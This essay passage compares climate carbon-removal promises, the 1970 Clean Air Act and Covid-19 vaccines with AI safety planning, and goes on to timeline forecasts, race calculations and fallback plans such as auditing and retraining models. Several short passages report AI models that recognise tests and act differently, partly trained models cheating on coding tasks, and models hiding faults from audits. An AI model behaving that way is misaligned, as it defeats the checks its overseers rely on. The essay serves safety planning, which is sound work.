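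McLaren and Markusson trace how this happened in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. In the early 2000s, modellers added carbon capture for fossil fuel power stations, which made a slow move away from coal look affordable. Companies built very little of it, but they could call new fossil fuel plants "CCS-ready" and go on building them. Modellers then added BECCS, at first as a way to save money, before the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific advisers. As emissions kept rising, the scenarios came to depend on BECCS, because the models showed almost no way to meet the targets without removing carbon dioxide later.

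The way the models treat time also favours removal. According to Anderson and Peters (2016), they often assume perfect knowledge of future technology and give less weight to future costs. The usual formula is:

cost in today's money = future cost ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the yearly discount rate and n is the number of years. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $300 in 50 years and the rate is 5%. The cost in today's money is 300 ÷ 1.05⁵⁰, or about $26, so the program selects removal over any emissions cut that costs more than $26 a tonne now. Because the calculation assumes perfect knowledge, it leaves out the chance that nobody ever builds the plants.

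In the IPCC's next assessment, 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with staying below 2°C needed the world to remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted after 2050. Fuss and colleagues found that these scenarios required bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) to remove 2 to 10 Gt a year by 2050. Many scenarios had BECCS working at large scale as early as 2030, but in 2016 the world had only one large demonstration plant. Anderson and Peters calculated that growing the crops for BECCS would typically take one to two times the area of India.

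The modellers included carbon removal because some emissions from farming, industry and transport are very hard to eliminate, and because the scenarios without removal cost substantially more. Fuss and colleagues wanted faster research into BECCS and did not think the world could easily discard it.

Ten years later, Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) estimated total removal at 2.2 Gt a year in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*. Forests and other long-established methods account for 99.9% of it, while new methods together remove about 0.002 Gt, or 2 million tonnes. BECCS contributes about half a million tonnes, hardly more than in 2017, and would have to grow about 4,000-fold to reach even the low end of the range for 2050.

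New carbon removal methods have together been growing by 40% a year, about as fast as successful technologies such as solar power. At that rate they would remove about 11 million tonnes in 2030, while the most ambitious scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C need 70 million. If the growth continued for more than 20 years, they would catch up with those scenarios shortly before 2050, so it is too early to say that relying on them has failed. But companies have recently built only 20% of the capacity they planned. Even if removal does catch up, any emissions it was supposed to offset in the meantime will have added to the warming.

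Demand for carbon removal is also fragile. Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for removal by new methods, and Edwards and colleagues point out that it recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. OpenAI's Superalignment team was similarly vulnerable because its computing power depended on one company's priorities.

### Whether the promise weakened the effort

*Mitigation deterrence* is the idea that the promise of removing carbon dioxide later leads people to cut emissions less now. McLaren and Markusson argue that climate policy has repeated this pattern with several technologies, including nuclear power and carbon capture. Each time, the prospect of better options arriving soon made costly, unpopular measures seem less urgent. They think this can happen even when scientists and modellers make such promises in good faith.

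Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) report in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* that carbon removal often replaces emission cuts in models, in both the near and long term. Researchers disagree about whether this also happens in the real world. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* that the answer depends largely on whether researchers study individuals or political and economic systems.

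Studies of individuals have had mixed results on whether learning about carbon dioxide removal weakens support for cutting emissions. Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, surveyed 984 American adults. People who read about certain kinds of removal felt less threatened by climate change, which indirectly lowered their support for cutting emissions. Kaitlin Raimi, one of the researchers, later worked on another study that reached a different conclusion, according to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*.

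Merk and Wagner ran a much larger test on Facebook for *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They showed about 340,000 users advertisements from an American environmental charity, some about removing carbon dioxide or reflecting sunlight away from the Earth and others about ordinary climate action. They then counted how many people liked the charity's page or signed up for its newsletter. The subject of the advertisement mostly made little difference, though Merk and Wagner acknowledge that a like is a very small action.

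These experiments are useful evidence about public opinion, but governments and companies decide how fast emissions fall. *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay*, by Markusson, Buck and colleagues, collects case studies of how both use the promise of removal. The Danish government, for example, gave a large role to biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon in soil. That allowed intensive livestock farming to continue, although biochar may never work at the scale the policy requires. Markusson and colleagues accept that few such studies exist, and all of theirs are about Europe.

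Estimates of the total effect are rough. *Beyond ‘doing both’* says that deterrence could be adding 0.3 to 1.5°C to the world's overshoot of the 1.5°C limit. One of its sources is McLaren (2020), who calls his estimates preliminary and focuses on plausible worst cases. Nobody can observe what governments would have done without the promise, and many would probably have put off expensive cuts anyway. But the promise did give them official scenarios in which slow cuts still met the target.

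Anderson and Peters argue that governments should plan as if carbon removal will not work at scale, while continuing to research it. A government that relies on removal and cuts emissions slowly will overshoot its temperature goal slightly for a while if removal succeeds, but will have helped put the world on a path towards something like 4°C if it fails. They call removal "not an insurance policy, but rather an unjust and high-stakes gamble", because the people most exposed to a failure are poor and emit little.

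Other scientists replied that someone who sees a person drowning should throw a life preserver even if it may not work. According to Geoengineering Monitor, a campaign site, Anderson and Peters answered that relying on carbon removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent because a rescue device might exist later.

Climate plans that don't rely on carbon removal are demanding. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall twice as fast in case negative emissions fail* describes a scenario that limits warming to 1.75°C without any removal. By the mid-2020s, the world would have needed to install 1,000 gigawatts of renewable power a year, four times the 2020 rate, and people would have had to fly much less. *Beyond ‘doing both’* recommends a less demanding safeguard, which is to set separate targets for emissions cuts and removals so that promises of one can't be used to hide a shortfall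 in the other.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within five or six years. Its chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, said that industries would "be asked to do what seems to be impossible at the present time". The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) calls this approach technology forcing, meaning that regulators set a limit that no commercial product can meet but that experiments or pilot projects have shown to be feasible.

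Regulators did not always have this power. In the 1950s a Los Angeles county official named Kenneth Hahn wanted to make pollution controls compulsory on cars, but the county's lawyers told him he could not until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market". Under that rule, carmakers could avoid regulation by not developing the device. The 1970 law set limits in grams per mile and let the companies choose the device.

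Carmakers fought the limits, and Congress postponed them twice. The dates come from EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994), a fact sheet from the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforced the law:

| Pollutant | Limit set in 1970 (grams per mile) | Original date | Outcome of the changes in 1974 and 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | Same limit from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | Same limit from 1981 |
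| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Weaker limit of 1.0 from 1981 |

The main solution was the catalytic converter, in which exhaust passes over small amounts of platinum and similar metals. The first converters turned carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead in petrol spoiled the catalyst, so oil companies also had to supply unleaded fuel. No new American cars had a converter in 1974, but more than 80% did in 1975.

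Nitrogen oxides took longer because the converter that removes all three pollutants works only if the engine keeps a precise mix of air and fuel. Carmakers achieved this with oxygen sensors and on-board computers. New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, but the original limit on nitrogen oxides began to apply only with the 1994 models. According to the EPA, new cars are now roughly 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

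The law allowed for some delay from the beginning. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the head of the EPA could suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. Before deciding, the agency made its own assessment of the technology and held hearings between 1972 and 1975, so carmakers could not get the extra year just by saying the task was impossible. When Congress allowed more time in 1974, it set weaker interim standards, and the first converters appeared the following year.

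A similar order to the same companies went badly. In 1970 the road safety regulator required new cars to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers had a working airbag by 1973, but airbags became mandatory in both front seats of all new cars only with the 1998 models. One explanation is that the safety regulator could postpone its own deadlines, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for a long delay, which made the emissions deadline more credible and harder to lobby against. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this explanation neglects how complicated the technologies were, especially where carmakers had to develop them together with their suppliers.

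### The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave its first volunteer an experimental vaccine in March, and on 2 December Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The mumps vaccine, one of the fastest before that, took about four years to develop in the 1960s.

Researchers developing COVID-19 vaccines had a long head start. They had learned from outbreaks of two related diseases, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, that a vaccine should target the spike protein on the virus's surface. By 2017 they knew how to hold a coronavirus spike in the shape that best trains the immune system. Other scientists had worked since the 1990s on vaccines made of messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein. They had tested several in people, but none had yet reached the market.

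Without such a start, money and urgency may not be enough. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine against the AIDS virus ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, after many trials, there was still no effective vaccine.

Governments also funded several vaccines at once. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, backed six main candidates based on three technologies, and paid to manufacture doses before anyone knew which would work. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. The real chance was probably lower, because all six targeted the same protein. Three of the six had American authorisation by the end of February 2021. Another, from Sanofi and GSK, fell far behind after it produced a weak immune response in older people. Outside the programme, the German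 company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine, but its first version was only 48% effective.

Regulators had defined success in advance. In June 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration said that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases. In the Pfizer trial, half of about 43,000 volunteers received the vaccine and half a placebo. Of the 170 who later fell ill with Covid-19, eight had received the vaccine and 162 the placebo:

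effectiveness = 1 − (8 ÷ 162) ≈ 95%

The test was clear but narrow. It measured illness over a few months, and protection against infection later weakened as the virus changed.

While they waited, governments closed schools and businesses, told people to keep apart, and expanded testing. Doctors learned in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved some of the sickest patients. These measures were costly and imperfect, and countries reported about 1.8 million deaths by the end of 2020. But they worked to some extent whether or not a vaccine ever came, and New Zealand used them to keep deaths very low until it could vaccinate.

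### What the successful bets had in common

| | Carbon removal | Car emissions | Covid-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One large BECCS plant in 2016 | Experimental devices | Years of research on coronaviruses and mRNA |
| Who had to deliver | Nobody in particular | Every company that wanted to sell cars | Several companies with large advance orders |
| Measure of success | Tonnes removed and safely stored | Grams per mile | Cases among vaccinated and unvaccinated people |
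| Action in the meantime | Cuts too small to stop emissions rising | Interim limits | Distancing, testing and treatment |
| Cost of lateness | Very long-lasting warming | More years of dirty air | More deaths and longer restrictions |

The search for an AIDS vaccine suggests that a good starting point helps, but it is not enough. Carmakers had the airbag on time and still took decades to fit it to every car. Difficulty with measurement also doesn't explain why BECCS has made so little progress, since engineers can meter the carbon dioxide that a plant captures and stores.

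The clearest difference is that companies had a strong reason to produce the converters and the vaccines. Carmakers that missed the emissions limits could not sell their cars, and vaccine companies had customers who had already promised to buy. The climate scenarios included removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, but no law required anyone to do it and few customers wanted to pay for it.

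Interim measures also mattered. Distancing and interim car standards reduced the harm while the technology was late. In the climate scenarios, expected carbon removal replaced some of the emissions cuts that would have limited the damage if removal failed. Four cases, counting airbags, are too few to show how much each feature contributed. The stakes also differed, since a late catalytic converter would have been only a nuisance even under a badly designed law.

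### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In some ways AI safety is in a better position than carbon removal. Anthropic's automated researchers could test an idea in half an hour, while a BECCS plant takes years to build and needs a lot of land. AI companies also have a commercial reason to do some safety work, because customers prefer models that follow instructions and don't lie. That incentive is weaker for faults that customers never notice, which include the most dangerous ones.

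Something like mitigation deterrence could happen in AI, because a developer who expects AI systems to solve alignment later has less reason to hold back now. As with the climate, nobody can observe what developers would have done without that expectation. Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 is some evidence that a company can pursue automated research and still slow down.

A law like the Clean Air Act would be hard to write for AI alignment because nobody can state a numerical limit. Congress did not need to know how a catalytic converter worked, since it could set a limit of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile and leave engineers to meet it.

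Even a good measure can fail if the product behaves differently during the test. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, although at Volkswagen people had designed the deception. Developers can check today's models in a similar way by monitoring how people use them, but they could not safely do this with a superintelligence.

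Work on automated research can bring forward the deadline it has to meet, whereas work on catalysts did not make cars dirtier and work on vaccines did not make the virus spread faster.

Carmakers could also fix the problem after missing the original deadlines, which may not be possible with a superintelligence. In 1974 and 1977, Congress postponed the standard and kept the cars on sale. AI developers can still make a delay in safety research survivable, but they would have to hold the new system back until it meets the standard. They could keep selling their existing models in the meantime.

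## How to estimate whether a breakthrough will come in time

A developer that plans to hold back a system until the safety research is finished needs some idea of how long the research will take. Nobody can give a reliable date, but rough calculations can show which assumptions a plan depends on and how much a delay would help. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the results are illustrations of the method rather than forecasts.

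### Multiplying the conditions

The simplest calculation turns the five questions about a plan into five conditions. People recognise the breakthrough, it exists by the deadline, it works on the systems that matter, those in charge use it, and someone notices in time if it is running late. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of holding and they are all independent. The chance that all five hold is:

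0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%

If a plan needs five independent conditions to hold, and each has an 80% chance of holding, the plan will fail about two times out of three. For the plan to have an 80% chance of success, each condition would need a chance of about 96%.

The usual objection is that anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. One mistake was to treat the stages as independent, when a candidate who survives the first few is probably stronger than he looked and so more likely to survive the rest.

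The same applies to AI safety. If alignment turns out to be easy, a method is more likely to exist by the deadline, to work on stronger models and to be cheap enough for companies to use. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is an easy one, where each condition has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is a hard one, where each has 65%. The average for a single condition is still 80%, but the chance that all five hold is higher:

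0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.5 × 77% + 0.5 × 12% ≈ 44%

Each condition that holds is evidence that we are in an easy world, where the remaining conditions are more likely to hold too. The first condition has an 80% chance of holding, but if the first four hold, the fifth has a 90% chance.

Simple multiplication is too pessimistic, as the objection says, but the plan is still more likely to fail than succeed. This overall estimate averages an easy world, where the plan would probably succeed, and a hard one, where it would almost certainly fail. Finding out early which world we are in could be worth more than raising the probability of any single condition by a few percentage points.

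Simple multiplication also leaves out other routes to a good outcome. Nobody needs to notice that the research is late if it arrives on time, so the fifth condition really belongs to a fallback. The first four conditions, if independent, have a 41% chance of all holding. If a fallback would work in 80% of the remaining cases, the total is:

0.41 + 0.59 × 0.8 ≈ 88%

That 80% is probably too high, because developers who wrongly believe the research has succeeded won't use the fallback. Even so, a moderately good fallback helps far more here than a small improvement in the research.

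### A race between two dates

The second condition, that the breakthrough exists by the deadline, is hard to estimate directly because both dates are uncertain. A simple model treats them as a race. It assumes that the tool has the same chance of arriving in any given month if it hasn't arrived already, and that the danger does too, though at a different rate. Statisticians call these exponential waiting times. The rate is 0.693 divided by the median, the time by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and:

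chance that the tool comes first = tool's rate ÷ (tool's rate + danger's rate)

Amodei would bet on a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, so this example uses the midpoint, 7.5 years, as the median for the tool. It uses a median of two years for the danger. The rates are then about 0.092 and 0.347 a year, and the tool comes first about 21% of the time. The tool's median is almost four times as long, and it comes first that often only because both dates are so uncertain.

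Now suppose that an agreement guarantees the danger won't arrive for three years, while work on the tool continues. The tool has a 24% chance of arriving during those years. If it doesn't, the original race begins:

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.21 ≈ 40%

The table repeats both calculations for other views about the danger.

| Median time to the danger | Tool first, no delay | Tool first, three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
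| 1 year | 12% | 33% |
| 2 years | 21% | 40% |
| 5 years | 40% | 55% |
| 10 years | 57% | 68% |

At this pace of research, a short delay adds little to the chance that the breakthrough will come in time. Amodei says Anthropic's training delay amounts to six weeks. Even if every developer delayed for that long, the chance would rise only from 21% to about 22%.

The model is crude, and its errors push the estimate in both directions. It gives the tool a 9% chance of arriving in the first year, which seems high for such a young field. If the tool had no chance of arriving in the first two years, its chance of coming first would halve. But Amodei said he would bet *strongly* on five to ten years. If that means an 80% chance within ten years, the median is 4.3 years and the tool's chance of coming first rises to 32%. The model also assumes that the tool will arrive eventually and that developers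 can use it the day it arrives. Its worst assumption, at least for automated research, is that the two dates are independent.

### When the same progress brings both

AI that can do alignment research can usually also help build stronger AI. If it made both kinds of work ten times faster, both medians would be a tenth as long, and the tool's chance of coming first would still be 21%. But there would be only a tenth of the time for anything that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty.

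For a plan that relies on automated research, the exact year matters less than the *window* between AI that can do much of the research and AI that is dangerous. The amount of research developers can fit into the window is:

years of research = speed relative to people × length of the window

Suppose that alignment needs ten more years of work at the human pace and that AI does the work ten times as fast. Developers then need a window of twelve months. In a four-month window, AI would complete only 3.3 years' worth of the work, and it would have to be thirty times as fast as humans to finish.

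Four months is within the range people have discussed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, describes what would have to happen for Anthropic's forecast to come true. In that timeline, AI fully automates research engineering in December 2026 and reaches the level of a "country of geniuses" three and a half months later. The essay gives only about a 6% chance of AI that powerful by early 2027.

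The *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025 by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, allowed about a year between full automation of coding and superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the gap would be about a year and a half. By July 2026, their preliminary figure was 75%.

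AI research could be automated soon and still leave time for a safety breakthrough before an intelligence explosion. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) responded that he now thought early automation of AI research was much more likely, but an intelligence explosion after it only moderately more likely. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger, but researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still slow the loop later on.

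In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that an AI that is superhuman at AI research may still need data from other fields before it can outdo experts in them, and that collecting this data could take a long time. METR's findings cover only AI research, so they are not evidence of how long the data collection would take. If it is slow, developers could have years with a very capable research assistant before they faced a superintelligence.

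There could also be no window. Filan once objected to Leike that an AI able to solve alignment might already be dangerous. A research system can do serious harm without being better than experts at everything.

A pause inside the window helps much more than one before it. If automated research runs at ten times human speed, a four-month pause in building stronger AI allows as much alignment research as a 3.3-year pause would today. In the race model, this pause raises the tool's chance of arriving in time from 21% to about 42%. It only works if the automated research is trustworthy and keeps its computing power. Somebody also has to recognise that the window has opened, and the evidence on that is already hard to interpret.

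### What the evidence says about the deadline

The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Kinniment and colleagues, it has been doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

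That would not mean that AI could replace someone for seven weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and that the tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. A horizon also averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

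ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate that would shift the date when AI reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

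It is much harder to say which time horizon would be dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an AI that could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one does.

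Models are also weaker where the work needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses could postpone the danger, but they also affect the alignment research that is hardest to check.

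Another sign of faster progress is how well models predict text after pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The error in predicting OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The faster trend covers less than a year, and the test uses only one company's code.

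Forecasters have reacted strongly to this sort of evidence, especially METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than trade the AI for the best human team in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

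They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend until it reaches the required level. The trend in how much faster company staff say AI makes them gave an estimate of mid-2028, and the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gave late 2027. They also selected the runs of their computer model in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, as they think METR's report implies. The median for those runs was February 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

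Tadepalli doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, and that alone would make progress faster. He also distrusts staff's estimates of their own productivity. He calculates that a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He puts the gain implied by that answer at only about 1.3 times.

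*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark with what AI does inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths that METR's trend implies are 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own research, and 41 times Google's. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, a factor of 33 would put it about 18 months behind. Naam thinks the gap is growing, so the delay would be longer. His comparison includes little or no data from Anthropic, where the reported acceleration is greatest, because the company hasn't published comparable figures.

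*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) falls between these positions, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Given the range of forecasts, he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback if it takes longer.

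It seems safer to test a plan against several forecast dates and see at which ones it fails, partly because forecasts change so quickly. In three months, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A developer who had planned around late 2029 would have a year and a half less to prepare under the new forecast.

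### How people estimate finishing dates

The other date to estimate is when the breakthrough will arrive, and people are usually too optimistic about when they will finish things. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in the 1970s. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it possibly could, they had predicted an average of only 49 days.

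People make this mistake because they imagine the steps of their own project and overlook the many ways it could be held up. Kahneman called this the inside view. People who take the outside view ignore the details at first and look at how long similar projects took.

Kahneman learned the difference in Israel, while helping to write a school textbook on decision-making. The team estimated that it would take between a year and a half and two and a half years to finish. Kahneman then asked a curriculum expert on the team how similar teams had fared. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, although his own estimate a moment earlier had been as short as everyone else's. The book took eight years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and it never used the book.

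*Reference-class forecasting* is a procedure for taking the outside view. A planner collects similar past projects, including abandoned ones, compares how long each took with its forecast, and uses the spread as a starting estimate. The planner then adjusts that estimate only for good reasons. Bent Flyvbjerg, who developed the method for large construction projects, found that railways cost on average 45% more than planned.

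Choosing the reference class is the difficult part of estimating when an AI safety breakthrough will come. The search for an AIDS vaccine has gone on for decades, while the Covid-19 vaccines took about a year. Someone who already favours a plan can easily find encouraging precedents, so it helps to use several classes and report all the estimates. Past projects may also be a poor guide if AI now does much of the research. Shortening the estimate for this reason is reasonable for research with checkable answers, where AI has sped up work the most, but riskier for other research.

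Even rough corrections can noticeably change the estimate. If the tool took 1.6 times as long as its backers expected, as the theses did, its median arrival time would rise from 7.5 years to about 12, and its chance of coming first would fall from 21% to 14%. If instead there were a 40% chance that it never arrived, as with the textbooks, its chance of coming first would fall to 13%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts of AI capabilities with 18 months of progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

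If people tend to expect safety research too early and dangerous capabilities too late, correcting either error lowers the estimated chance that the research comes first. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters can overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. Its new tasks are harder, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but her first guess may have been quite good.

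### Comparing the plan with the alternatives

A plan that is unlikely to succeed may still be better than every alternative. Before abandoning it, a developer has to estimate the chance of a good outcome for each option, including waiting while its rivals carry on.

Suppose a company thinks that things will go well 40% of the time if it goes ahead, and 30% of the time if it stops and a less careful rival gets there first. It also thinks that its stopping might persuade the others to stop, in which case everyone would have time to do the research properly and the chance would be 90%. If the probability of persuading them is *q*, then:

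chance of a good outcome from stopping = q × 90% + (1 − q) × 30%

This equals 40% when *q* is about 17%. If *q* is lower, going ahead is the better choice, however bad a 40% chance may be, and if it is higher, the company should stop. The argument about rivals therefore depends on how likely they are to follow, a number that companies rarely state.

In the race model, a three-year delay, which an agreement could provide, nearly doubled the tool's chance of coming first without making any researcher more productive. A company can seek an agreement while it continues its safety research, so it shouldn't treat these as competing plans. It should compare going ahead now with going ahead later under an agreement, and discount the second option for the chance that the agreement breaks down or that someone evades it. Waiting has other disadvantages too, such as delaying medical treatments.

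Theft also affects the comparison. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. If so, when a careful company goes ahead, a rival it considers less careful may get its system too, and the company's 40% is too high.

A company's estimate of its rivals' chances deserves the most suspicion. If three companies each put their own chance of success at 40% and the others' at 30%, each will conclude it should go ahead, though at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

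## Fallback plans for when the breakthrough is late

A company that trusts its own chances in the race can still find that its safety research is late. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they would slow down or stop in some circumstances. A statement like that works as a fallback only if it comes with five things:

1. A trigger that people can see before the deadline. Once a system is already dangerous, the trigger has come too late.
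2. A defined action. "We will be more careful" is not an action, whereas "we will not start a training run larger than the last one" is.
3. Means prepared beforehand, such as saved copies of earlier models, contracts that allow for a delay, or trained inspectors.
4. Someone with the authority to act. OpenAI's 2023 footnote named nobody.
5. A cost that this party will accept. Anthropic's promise to pause had a trigger and an action, but the company dropped it when the cost came close.

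The trigger needs a head start because the fallback takes time to carry out. If a capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time the fallback needs ÷ doubling time)

METR's time horizon, for example, doubles about every 3.6 months. A fallback that takes four months to carry out therefore needs a trigger set at about 46% of the dangerous horizon, and one that takes a year needs a trigger set at about 10%. Nobody knows which horizon is dangerous, so a cautious trigger will sometimes go off when there is no danger. A developer can tolerate these false alarms if the early triggers start actions that take little effort and can be reversed, and only the later ones stop the work.

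### Backups that fail for different reasons

Suppose a developer has two fallbacks, each with a 30% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

But suppose both require the chief executive to accept a long delay, and there is only a one-in-three chance of that. If the chief executive does accept, each fallback works 90% of the time. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now:

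⅓ × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 33%

The second fallback has added 3 percentage points instead of 21. The table gives other cases in which each fallback has a 30% chance.

| How the two fallbacks are related | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| They always work or fail together | 30% |
| Both need a condition that has a one-in-three chance | 33% |
| Both need a condition that has a 60% chance | 45% |
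| They are independent | 51% |
| They work in opposite circumstances | 60% |

The last row describes the best a developer can do. For example, one fallback might work only if alignment is fairly easy, and the other only if alignment is so visibly hard that governments agree to stop.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* applies similar reasoning to main plans. Google's plan, for example, depends on eight conditions, but at one point any of three alternatives would be enough: people manage to align the first AI researcher, misalignment is easy to spot, or that researcher doesn't need to be aligned. The essay recommends more alternatives of this kind.

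The four proposals below differ in what they depend on. The five questions for main plans apply to them too.

### Bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, sets out a plan in case AI reaches the level of human experts before anyone understands alignment deeply. It compares the plan to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model with today's methods and audit it at several points, using many tools at once. If an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. If their attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans. Once the audits find nothing, they release the model and monitor it in use.

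Anthropic had already done this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that they cheated on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan is less likely to be late, because most of the tools already exist in some form. Bowman thinks that no single check is reliable enough, but that about half a dozen, each built to a high standard, should catch any dangerous model of roughly human ability. The plan's weak point is that developers may not be able to tell whether it has worked. They stop when they see no more warning signs, but a model that hides its faults well would also show none.

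Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the checks miss 5% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one attempt in ten does, the figure is 31%:

(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31%

In the harder case, developers would need about seven attempts on average to get a model that passed, compared with two in the easier one. A developer that has needed many attempts should therefore trust the eventual pass less, and could decide in advance to stop after a set number.

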